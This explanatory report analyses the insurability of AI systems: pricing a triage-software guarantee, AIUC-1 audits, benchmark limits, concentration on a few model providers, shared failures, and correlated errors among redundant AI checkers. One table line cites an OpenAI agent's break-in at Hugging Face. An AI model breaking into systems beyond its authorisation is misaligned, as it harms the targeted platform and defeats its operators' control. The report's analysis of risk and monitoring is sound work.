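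Insurers use scenarios to estimate losses that have not happened yet. Suppose an update makes the triage system miss 40% of heart attacks for three months before anyone notices. About 500 patients have heart attacks in that time, and the system misses 200 of them instead of the usual 20. If nurses still catch nine in ten, 18 more errors than usual reach patients, leading to 0.9 extra claims and a loss of $270,000. An underwriter who gives this a 2% chance each year adds $5,400 to the expected loss, and one who gives it 10% adds $27,000. They have no data to determine which estimate is right. How the nurses would behave after months with a system that was usually correct matters even more. If they caught only half the errors, the loss would be about $1.5 million.

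### Pricing a performance guarantee

A performance guarantee is easier to price, because a test can measure exactly what the contract promises. Suppose the seller of the triage software promises that it will rank no more than 5% of heart attacks too low over a year. If the software does worse, the seller owes the hospital group $1 million, and an insurer covers that payment.

The insurer first runs the software on 1,000 past cases that doctors later confirmed as heart attacks. It misses 40, a rate of 4%. For a measured rate p and a test of n cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

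p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives an interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The interval extends above the promised 5%, so the test has not ruled out that the software is already worse than promised.

The insurer then needs the chance that the rate in the coming year will exceed 5%. That rate can differ from 4% because the test was only a sample, and because the year's 2,000 patients will be a sample too. If m is the number of patients in the year, the standard deviation of the difference between the two measured rates is:

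√(p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

With these figures, the standard deviation is 0.76 percentage points. The threshold is one percentage point, or 1.32 standard deviations, above the measured rate, and a normal distribution gives a 9.4% chance of exceeding it. The expected loss is therefore $94,000.

If the insurer sells 100 such guarantees on systems that fail independently, it expects 9.4 breaches a year and should prepare for 18 in a 1-in-200 year. It needs $8.6 million of capital on top of the expected losses. At 8%, that capital costs about $6,900 per guarantee, which brings the premium before expenses to about $101,000.

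Most of that covers the insurer's uncertainty about the true miss rate. If the insurer knew the rate was 4%, it would put the chance of a breach at only 1.1%.

| What the insurer has to go on | Chance of breach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the true rate is 4% | 1.1% | $11,000 |
| 10,000 test cases, 4% missed | 1.9% | $19,000 |
| 1,000 test cases, 4% missed | 9.4% | $94,000 |
| The same 1,000 cases, followed by an untested update | 21.3% | $213,000 |
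| 1,000 cases on the updated software, 4.5% missed | 26.7% | $267,000 |

Another 9,000 test cases would cut the expected loss by $75,000 a year, so a larger test could easily pay for itself. But if the software was trained on those cases, or they don't resemble the hospital's own patients, a larger test would only make the insurer more confident in a wrong estimate.

In the fourth row, the provider replaces the underlying model on the first day of the policy, so the test measured software that no longer runs. Suppose the insurer believes that updates do not change the miss rate on average, but that any one of them typically moves it up or down by a percentage point. The standard deviation grows to √(0.76² + 1²), or 1.26 points, and the expected loss more than doubles. The expected loss rises even though the update is as likely to help as to harm, because the insurer pays out if the software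 gets worse and gains much less if it improves.

The insurer could test again. In the last row, the updated software misses 45 cases out of 1,000 instead of 40. Chance could easily explain that difference, yet the expected loss is nearly three times the original $94,000. The seller could fairly object to paying that much more because of five more missed cases.

Zhu's suggested contract wording would require the customer to report any change that materially raises the risk, such as giving the system more autonomy or removing an approval step, but not every routine refresh of the model. This reduces paperwork, but the change here was a routine refresh, and nobody can tell whether it raised the risk until someone runs the test. A guarantee like this one probably needs either a fixed model version or a new test after each change.

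The seller also has to promise a limit on false alarms, because software that ranks every patient as urgent never misses a heart attack. Zhu warns that the measurements must be independent and hard to manipulate, and that the contract should be explicit about *basis risk*, the chance that the payment doesn't match the buyer's actual loss. For example, the hospital group could miss 4.9% of heart attacks, lose several lawsuits and collect nothing.

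### What an AIUC-1 audit examines

Liability insurance for an AI agent covers many kinds of failure, so insurers can't price it from a single error rate. To address this, AIUC introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other standards.

| Standard | Publisher | Updated | Tests with a pass mark | Treatment of false statements by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
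| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Probably every five years | No | Doesn't mention them |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the American standards agency | Every few years | No | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | No | Has a general check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Requires particular safeguards and outside tests |

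Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use audits that begin with a thorough inspection. Auditors check technical safeguards, such as filters on the system's inputs and outputs and limits on the tools it can use. They also examine how the company responds to incidents, when the system hands a case to a person, and what the company's legal policies allow. The company gets time to fix what they find before a second round. The technical tests then recur about every quarter, and the full audit every year. This approach matches AIUC-1's cycle of quarterly tests and revisions.

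For the hospital group, the auditors might check whether the system shows the nurse which entries in the patient's record support a ranking. To guard against invented facts, AIUC-1 calls for such citations and for filters that check whether a statement has support.

An insurer can require a certificate before offering any cover. Tests under normal conditions show how often the system fails, which gives the insurer the probability in the formula. *Red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, gives an idea of how bad a failure could be. The insurer can offer a discount for the safeguards listed, and at renewal it may charge more or withdraw cover if the customer has failed to fix a problem.

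Red teaming puts a lower bound on how severe the worst case could be, although Trout and colleagues say it puts an upper bound on severity. If testers get a system to leak one patient's record, the insurer knows the worst case is at least that bad, but if they fail, somebody else may still succeed. Even for ordinary random errors, a test with no failures in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. An agent that handles a million requests a year could then fail 3,000 times. Attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so they could succeed much more often than that rate suggests.

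AIUC-1 also includes no controls for the companies that supply the foundation model or cloud computing. A certificate can therefore show that the hospital group runs its system carefully, but it gives insurers little information about a defect that the group shares with a thousand other hospitals.

The standard is part of a larger plan by Trout and colleagues, who want insurers, brokers, modelling firms and regulators to build eight things together: shared incident data, models of accumulation, standards, consistent policy wording, better selection of customers, pricing based on tests, monitoring during the policy, and expert handling of incidents and claims. These parts depend on one another. For example, an insurer that excludes failures of the foundation model can enforce the exclusion only if it can tell from logs whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault, and customers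 may not keep those logs unless a standard requires them to.

Trout and colleagues think that limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if all eight parts are in place, at least 20 times today's ceiling of $50 million. They acknowledge a cold-start problem, since each part is less useful until the others exist.

### When the evaluator also sells the policy

AIUC, which maintains AIUC-1, both certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The obvious objection is that a firm that makes money from selling policies has a reason to certify its customers. Some industry figures also call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

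Trout and colleagues reply that independent testers have weaker incentives than insurers. A tester that wrongly passes a system may lose some reputation, but an insurer that does so pays the claims. They also point out that insurers have run this kind of scheme before. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and its mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable.

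The argument about incentives holds for an insurer that keeps the risk, but AIUC is a managing general agent, so other insurers pay its claims. If it earns a commission on each policy, a lenient test brings it revenue immediately and leaves the cost of claims to those insurers. Giving AIUC a share of the profits or losses would reduce that temptation, as would using outside auditors whom the customer can't choose. Underwriters Laboratories also differs from AIUC because it tested products for a whole industry of insurers and didn't sell policies itself.

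Trout and colleagues disclose the same conflict of interest in their comparison of standards. Their disclaimer says that three of the report's authors work for AIUC, although the author list shows four. They applied the same criteria to all four standards, relied on the published texts and listed AIUC-1's disadvantages, such as being more rigid and burdensome. Their outside co-authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than the other standards.

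### Gallagher Re on benchmarks and restricted models

Many insurers will have no audit to rely on and may turn to benchmarks, standard tests that score models on a fixed set of questions. In June 2026, Gallagher Re argued in its report *Anthropic's Fourth Way* that these scores are a poor basis for a price (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises five complaints about benchmarks. They measure ability, but a capable model can still invent facts or behave inconsistently. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which inflates the scores. Testing all models in the same narrow way encourages them to become alike. The tests don't show whether many customers would suffer failures at once, and no fixed set of questions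 can represent the full variety of real requests.

Leading models also score too close to the maximum on some tests for an underwriter to tell good risks from bad. Gallagher Re cites Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 95% on a science test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored about 98% on a programming test. Better tests exist, including one that checks whether a model declines to answer rather than giving a wrong answer. One broad set of tests cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, so cost is hardly an obstacle for a large policy.

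Evidence from another field, child safety, supports the complaint. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and concluded that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate the harms people report most often. It recommends, among other measures, checking users' ages and checking for consent to appear in generated images. These checks are part of the product around the model, so an insurer that looked only at the model's scores would not know whether they existed.

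Gallagher Re also warns about models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic released Mythos only to vetted partners, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* quotes Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, as saying, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Insurers covering such a model would charge for their own uncertainty, as the insurer in the guarantee example did when it had only 1,000 test cases.

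Pocock's claim is probably too strong for most AI insurance. The insurer in that example tested the finished triage software without needing access to the model's internals. A hospital also can't build on a model that the provider hasn't released to it.

Restricted models matter more for cyber insurance, where the customer may be attacked with someone else's model. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time from when a software flaw is disclosed to when it is first exploited fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Here, too, insurers had some information about restricted models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same offensive tasks.

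### Do insurers reward good controls?

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, such as a second login step and reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Both figures are maximums, so the typical customer may save much less.

Insurers can reward good controls only if they can recognise them. Questionnaires are a weak tool for this because customers often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe only one day in the year. CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' claims about their security.

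Insurers may already put too much trust in how their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed it adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. But the two surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap may overstate the problem.

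It is less clear that discounts and inspections prevent losses. Trout and colleagues concede that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have made anyone safer. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime, since an extortionist may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay. They offer two pieces of evidence against the skeptics.

The first comes from the 20 largest American cyber insurers. Trout and colleagues divided them into four equal groups by *loss ratio*, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The best group's loss ratios averaged 29% below the market's. When ransomware surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst groups widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better selection of customers and better security advice.

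Sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and the worst, even if all of them are equally skilled. If 20 identical insurers had loss ratios with a standard deviation of 22 points from luck alone, the best five and the worst five would differ by about 53 points on average. A bad year for ransomware would widen the gap because it makes every insurer's results more volatile. The comparison would be more informative if the same companies did well year after year, or if someone had sorted them beforehand by how strictly they checked security. Trout and colleagues mention that two insurers known for their security services, Corvus and Beazley, report similarly low loss ratios, but two successful companies are weak evidence.

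Their other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy. This is more encouraging because it compares losses directly. But insurers turn away applicants with poor security, and careful companies may be more inclined to buy cover, so the survey can't show how much insurers reduced losses at the companies they covered.

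A better study would follow similar companies with and without a particular control and count their claims. If the control halves the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, the study would need about 2,300 companies with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's claims. Established cyber insurers may have that many customers, but a new AI insurer probably doesn't. A standard that changes every quarter could also alter the control before the year is over.

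## When does dependence on one provider become uninsurable?

Good controls would not protect the hospital group from a fault at the company that supplies its model. Insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that they cannot afford a provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses—a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (quoted by CSIS).

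### How one failure reaches many deployers

A provider's failure can reach its customers through an outage, a faulty update, a security compromise, or the withdrawal of a model by its maker or a government. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, gives examples of all four.

| Route | What happens at the hospital group | Policy most likely to pay | What could prevent payment |
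|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Rankings stop | Cyber | The outage is short, or the policy covers only the group's own computers |
| Faulty update | Rankings continue but get worse | Medical malpractice | An AI exclusion |
| Security compromise | An attacker alters the model or steals records | Cyber, plus malpractice if patients are harmed | The policy covers only breaches of the group's own computers |
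| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Possibly cyber | Nobody attacked anything, and the shutdown was deliberate |

Cyber policies often include business interruption cover, which replaces income lost while a system is down. *Contingent* business interruption cover extends this to failures at a supplier. The insurance broker Brown & Brown notes that payment may depend on whether the policy's definition of the customer's computer system includes outside services. Some insurers now extend the cover to outages or corrupted output at an AI vendor, but customers have to request and negotiate this, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

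A faulty update fits cyber policies less well. The law firm Reed Smith describes a policy from the insurer Beazley that covers system failure, defined as "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems". An update that crashes the triage software meets that definition, but one that makes it miss more heart attacks does not, because the software keeps running. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that a model that deteriorates without a breach may fall outside typical cyber cover and may not fit traditional policies either. The hospital group would then have to rely on its malpractice insurance.

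Cyber insurers are most familiar with security compromises. In 2025, ransomware hit MUSE, a check-in system that many airlines and airports share, and disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. A source quoted by S&P Global (2025) described the attack as the kind of event insurers watch closely, because one vendor's failure leads to many small and medium claims at dozens of insurers. It was unclear whether the three airports had cyber insurance or whether the disruption would trigger it.

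The clearest case of withdrawal came at 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, and it stopped working at 9:59pm. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

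A customer who lost income in those weeks would have had trouble claiming under wording like Beazley's. The interruption was unplanned from the customer's side, but Anthropic switched the models off on purpose. The shutdown was not a security failure either, because that requires a malicious act.

### How concentrated the market is

The payments company Ramp tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of these customers paid for some AI product in October 2026. Of all the customers, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, so nearly four in five of the businesses that paid for AI paid Anthropic.

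Many businesses pay more than one provider. The first two shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of Ramp's businesses must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian's earlier post, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% the year before. But a second provider isn't necessarily a substitute for the first. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another. In that case, a failure at either provider stops part of the business, and the insurer's customer is exposed to two events instead of one.

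Ramp's index also misses some dependence. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index excludes free tools and AI features built into other software. A hospital that buys triage software from a company that pays Anthropic would not show up as an Anthropic customer.

Two estimates of spending on AI models put the largest provider's share at 40% or more, but they differ on which provider that is. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic receives 40% of what large companies spend on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Each firm has invested in the company it ranks first.

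For an insurer, the largest provider's share can matter more than the number of providers. Suppose the 1,000 hospital groups from the earlier example use four models, and each model has an independent 1% yearly chance of a defect that costs every group using it $1 million. If each model has 250 users, a 1-in-200 year costs $250 million and the premium before expenses is $29,200 per group. If the models instead have 40%, 27%, 21% and 12% of the users, a 1-in-200 year costs $400 million and the premium rises to $41,200, although the expected loss is still $10,000 per group.

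Heavy use is also concentrated among a few customers. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue from businesses. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median business spends $16.32 per employee per month, which suggests that many companies could do without AI for a few days. But spending is a poor guide to liability, because a hospital may pay a few cents for a ranking and face a $300,000 claim if the ranking is wrong.

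### Which criteria concentration violates

Leung and colleagues applied their six insurability criteria to dependence on a few foundation models. Provider failures are random, and insurers can partly estimate their probability from providers' public status pages and incident reports. Moral hazard is low because customers do not control the provider. However, the losses are not independent, and the largest possible loss grows with the number of customers. Customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover that loss, such as the $89,200 premium for 1,000 hospitals on one model. Leung and colleagues conclude that the risk is uninsurable because it fails the independence and affordability criteria.

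Reinsurers cover hurricanes, which also cause many losses at once, but Leung and colleagues see two differences between hurricanes and model failures. A hurricane comes from outside the system it damages, and its severity depends on something measurable, such as wind speed. Insurers have no comparable measure for estimating the damage when a model starts inventing facts in response to certain questions.

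The assessment seems to understate moral hazard. Customers can't control a provider, but they choose which one to use and whether to pay for a fallback. A hospital insured against outages has less reason to buy a fallback.

They also rate false output as meeting the independence criterion, although one of their examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model invent facts. A wrong ranking caused by one hospital's settings is an ordinary insurable error, but if the provider's update causes it, the same error occurs everywhere. The underwriter can't know in advance which kind the policy will have to cover.

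### What shared failures have cost

The best-documented shared failure involved ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It put the average loss at $44 million per company, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

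Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had large retentions and limits that were low compared with what an outage could cost them. Cyber policies also usually have a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours before business interruption cover begins, and a quick fix allowed many companies to recover before it ended, according to *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Guy Carpenter put insured losses worldwide at $300 million to $1 billion and estimated that the failure affected under 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

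CyberCube estimated losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, or roughly 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. All three estimates came from models run soon after the event, before insurers had settled the claims.

CyberCube said that the failure could be the largest insured loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance, but also that insurers should expect a loss of that size every two to six years. If both statements are right, past losses are a poor guide to future ones, most likely because the market used to be much smaller. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) puts global premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2024, so a failure that year affected far more insured companies than a similar one would have in 2005.

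In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted companies around the world. Claims Journal's *Insurance Claims After AWS Outage Won't be a One-Size-Fits-All Solution* (2025) reported that customers' losses would probably be significant, but called the outage another near miss for insurers. Customers were unlikely to recover money from AWS, because its service agreement says it isn't liable for outages. Such terms also hurt insurers, which often try to recover what they have paid from whoever caused the loss.

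For AI, CyberCube's 2026 report sorts possible events into six families.

| Event family | What goes wrong | One of the report's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design or training of the AI breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for a report that cost about 440,000 Australian dollars |
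| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision by itself | An OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes injury or damage | A $243 million verdict over a Tesla crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Someone uses AI to attack people or computers | A deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model or its infrastructure fails | The withdrawal of Fable 5 |

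The report has no modelled losses for any family. Its dollar figures all come from individual companies, and it gives none for the one family defined by shared failure. It also sorts losses into families by what the AI did, which could hide accumulation. If a provider's update made triage systems everywhere miss heart attacks, insurers might record hundreds of separate cases of bad information and only later discover that they had one cause.

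Insurers also struggle to find out which policyholders depend on which models. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but can't easily show what for. Without that information, an insurer can add up the policy limits of all the policyholders that use a model, but it can't tell how many of them would suffer a serious loss.

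### When insurers would withdraw cover

An insurer can cover a provider's failure only if it has enough money to pay everyone who claims at once. If it has $200 million available for such an event and limits each policy to $1 million, it can insure 200 hospital groups that use the same model. It would have to turn away the 201st, however well that group ran its triage system.

A working substitute reduces the loss. When Fable 5 disappeared, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them, Opus 4.8. The research firm Forrester concluded that companies should test fallback models before they need them and list every process tied to a single model. Testing matters especially for triage, because a hospital that switches to an untested model ends the outage but doesn't know how often the new model will be wrong. The substitute must also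 handle the extra demand if thousands of other customers switch to it on the same day.

Cover is harder to sustain if outsiders cannot test the model. An insurer can test one hospital's finished software, as in the performance guarantee example, but testing 1,000 hospitals' software on the same cases reveals little more about a shared defect than testing one. If the cases include no patients with an unusual symptom, all 1,000 systems may pass and then fail together when such patients arrive. Finding such a defect takes broader tests of the model itself, which outsiders can run only with the provider's permission.

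As in the guarantee example, an update can make a good test obsolete, and a provider may release several during a one-year policy. According to Laux and colleagues, Fable 5 came back with new guardrails. An insurer that had tested it in June would therefore have been covering a somewhat different product in July. Using a fixed version would avoid this, but only while the provider keeps it running.

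Reinsurers could also force insurers to withdraw. Leung and colleagues say reinsurers could treat a model failure like a named storm and cap what they pay for each event, or exclude it and make insurers buy separate cover. Suppose an insurer could owe $1 billion after one provider's failure, and its reinsurers pay everything above $100 million. If the reinsurers exclude such failures at the next renewal, the insurer's own possible loss rises from $100 million to $1 billion.

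Of these conditions, only a lack of capital forces an insurer to withdraw. An insurer with ten customers who depend on the same model could tolerate secrecy, frequent updates and having no substitute, because it could afford to pay all ten.

### The order of retreat

Insurers tend to reduce coverage in steps, starting with the one that loses them the least business. They first lower the limit for shared events, then exclude those events, and finally refuse to sell the policy.

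Lower limits for shared events let customers keep most of their cover. The insurer of 1,000 hospital groups could keep its $1 million limit for a group's own errors and apply the $100,000 limit from the earlier example only when a provider's failure affected many customers. CSIS reports that some insurers already cap all AI losses in cyber and professional liability policies at a small fraction of the policy limit. Chubb set a closer precedent in 2021, when it introduced separate limits and retentions for "widespread events" in cyber insurance.

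An exclusion for provider events would go further and remove the shared loss altogether. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to adopt such exclusions, and lower limits for shared events, before any government scheme appears. Cyber insurers have long used similar clauses, commonly excluding failures of the power grid, telephone networks and the core of the internet. Such failures could affect nearly every customer, and no customer can prevent them. The same would be true of a failure at a dominant AI provider.

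War exclusions show how hard it can be to define a shared event. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers argued that the war exclusions in their property policies applied. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in a case over the drug company Merck's losses of about $1.4 billion. By then, Lloyd's had told its insurers to write more specific exclusions into their cyber policies, covering state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. *The Policyholder Review* (2025), from the London law firm Stewarts, still included cyber warfare among the unresolved issues.

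Whether a provider event leads to a dispute would probably depend on how it causes the loss. Everyone can see when a provider is offline, and a government directive is dated and signed. After a wrong ranking, however, the insurer would have to prove that the provider's update caused it, while the hospital could point to its own settings or a nurse's mistake. An exclusion would therefore be easiest to enforce for outages and withdrawals, which waiting periods and fallbacks already make cheaper.

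Insurers can skip the early steps when the danger is immediate. CSIS recounts that ships lost one kind of war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, during the war with Iran. Cyber insurers usually can't cancel a policy that quickly, so most would have to wait for the next renewal.

### The case for insuring a shared provider

One well-run provider may fail less often than a thousand hospitals that each maintain their own software, and repair faults faster. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after about 90 minutes, and 90% of the affected systems were working again 19 hours later, according to figures CyberCube cites. Few hospitals have engineers who could find and fix such a fault as quickly.

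Faster repair would lower premiums much more than fewer failures would. In the example of 1,000 hospital groups on one model, each group pays $89,200 because the insurer holds enough money to cover a $1 billion loss. If better engineering cut the yearly chance of a defect from 1% to 0.1% and the insurer still held that money, the premium would fall only to about $80,900. If faster repair instead halved each group's loss, the premium would halve to $44,600. An insurer that held only enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year could ignore the 0.1% defect and charge $1,000, but it would go bankrupt if the defect appeared.

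Insurers have also absorbed the shared failures that have happened so far. Nearly a year after the CrowdStrike failure, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect was negligible, though they also called the failure a "close call" (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). CyberCube judged that the loss was far below the 1-in-200-year events for which leading insurers hold capital. It added that an attack that spread ransomware by the same route would have cost far more.

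The CrowdStrike failure is only partial evidence that insurers can absorb such losses, because they had insured only a small share of the losses it caused. Parametrix estimates that the largest companies bore at least 80% of their losses themselves.

Waiting periods and limits reduce the insurer's share of a loss, and insurers could use them for AI outages too. Suppose an outage costs each of the 1,000 hospital groups $50,000 an hour. Each group's policy pays only for losses after an eight-hour waiting period, up to $1 million.

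| Length of outage | Loss per group | Insurer pays per group | Insurer pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 19 hours | $950,000 | $550,000 | $550 million |
| 72 hours | $3.6 million | $1 million | $1 billion |

The waiting period excludes short outages, which are probably the most common. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* mentions frequent Claude outages in spring 2026, and if most lasted only a few hours, insurers would have owed little or nothing. The limit caps what the insurer pays each group for a long outage, but the insurer still needs $1 billion if every group reaches its limit.

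Waiting periods and fast repair do much less to limit losses from a faulty update. Liability insurance has no waiting period, since a patient can suffer harm within minutes, and fast repair depends on someone noticing the fault. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers immediately, whereas a model that gives some heart attacks too low a priority may appear to work normally for months. Ordinary outages therefore look insurable at modest limits, even when many customers share a provider, but a defect that goes unnoticed while claims build up at every hospital is harder to insure.

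### What would settle the disagreement

Leung and colleagues say that a serious provider failure would prove them wrong if it caused losses at many customers without significantly disrupting the insurance market. The CrowdStrike failure came close to meeting that test for ordinary software. For AI, the most informative case would be a model that gave harmful answers at thousands of companies. If insurers paid the resulting claims and renewed the policies on similar terms, it would be hard to argue that dependence on one provider is uninsurable.

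The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a weak test of dependence on one provider. Customers lost the model for more than two weeks, but it had been available for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. They could also still use Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for a year would be a much stronger test.

The optimistic view would be wrong if one provider's failure led to valid claims that insurers could not pay despite their limits and waiting periods. New exclusions would be weaker evidence against it, because an insurer may exclude a risk it could afford but doesn't understand. Insurers could estimate their exposure before a disaster by asking each customer which models it depends on and adding up the policy limits for each provider. An insurer whose total for the largest provider is below its available capital could survive that provider's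 worst failure, however likely that failure is.

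## Do AI systems run by different operators fail independently?

Paying two operators protects the hospital group only if one of them keeps working when the other fails. *Fault tolerance* is the engineering term for a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its parts fail. A *common-cause failure* defeats it because several redundant parts fail at once for a shared reason, such as a defect in a model that both operators run.

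### Failover, voting and checking

With *failover*, a second system takes over when the first stops. The hospital group would use one operator's copy and switch to the other's if the first stopped responding. Surviving f such stoppages takes f + 1 copies, so one spare is enough for one stoppage. Failover depends on detecting the failure, however, so the group would not switch if the first copy kept running and ranked heart attacks as indigestion.

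With *voting*, several systems rank the same patient and the majority decides, so the correct systems can overrule a wrong one. Outvoting f wrong systems takes f + 1 correct ones, or 2f + 1 in all, which is three systems for one fault and five for two.

With *checking*, one system reviews another's work. A second model might read each ranking alongside the patient's record and flag any that seem doubtful. This takes only two systems, but neither has a majority when they disagree, so a nurse has to decide.

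The 2f + 1 rule assumes that a reliable counter receives every vote. If the copies have to agree among themselves, and a faulty one may send conflicting messages, it takes 3f + 1 copies. Suppose operators A, B and C keep a shared queue. B tells A that a patient is urgent and tells C that the patient can wait. If C then tells A what it heard, A cannot tell whether B sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting. With a fourth operator, the three honest ones can share what B told each of them and reach the same result by taking the majority. Fewer copies are enough if the operators sign their messages, so that nobody can misreport them, and the messages arrive within a known time. The hospital group could avoid the problem by counting the votes on its own computer.

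Both formulas hold only if at most f copies are wrong. If three copies of one model misread the same symptom, the vote is three to zero for the wrong ranking, and adding four more copies would make it seven to zero.

### How often two systems fail together

If two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of why this estimate is usually too low for software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI systems that check each other.

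Let x be a case, such as one patient, and let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that systems A and B fail on it. Suppose that for any given patient the two failures are independent. Then, averaging over all patients:

chance that both fail = average of a(x) × b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The last step is the definition of covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

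Suppose 90% of heart attacks have typical symptoms, and each triage system misses 1% of those. The other 10% have unusual symptoms, and each system misses 31% of them. Each system then misses 4% overall, the same rate as in the earlier examples. If the two systems' misses were independent across all patients, both would miss 0.16% of them. If the misses are independent only within each symptom group, both systems miss 0.01% of the typical cases and 9.6% of the unusual ones, or 0.97% overall. The extra 0.81 percentage points are the covariance.

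The two systems in this example could have different code, staff and training data. They fail together only because some patients are hard to diagnose. If neither system's failure rate falls as cases get harder, the covariance between their failures cannot be negative, and it is zero only in special cases, such as when one system's failure rate is the same for every case. Ghanem argues that shared training makes joint failures more likely, because a model that tends to make a certain mistake also tends to miss it when checking.

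The *coincident-failure ratio*, R, is how often two parts fail together, divided by how often they would if they were independent:

R = chance that both fail / (failure rate of A × failure rate of B)

Independent systems have an R of 1. In the heart attack example R is 0.97/0.16, or about 6.

R can also be below 1. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that systems built by deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent systems would, if each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose the second triage system misses 1% of the unusual cases and 4.3% of the typical ones, which still averages 4%. The share of patients that both systems miss is then 0.07%, and R is 0.44.

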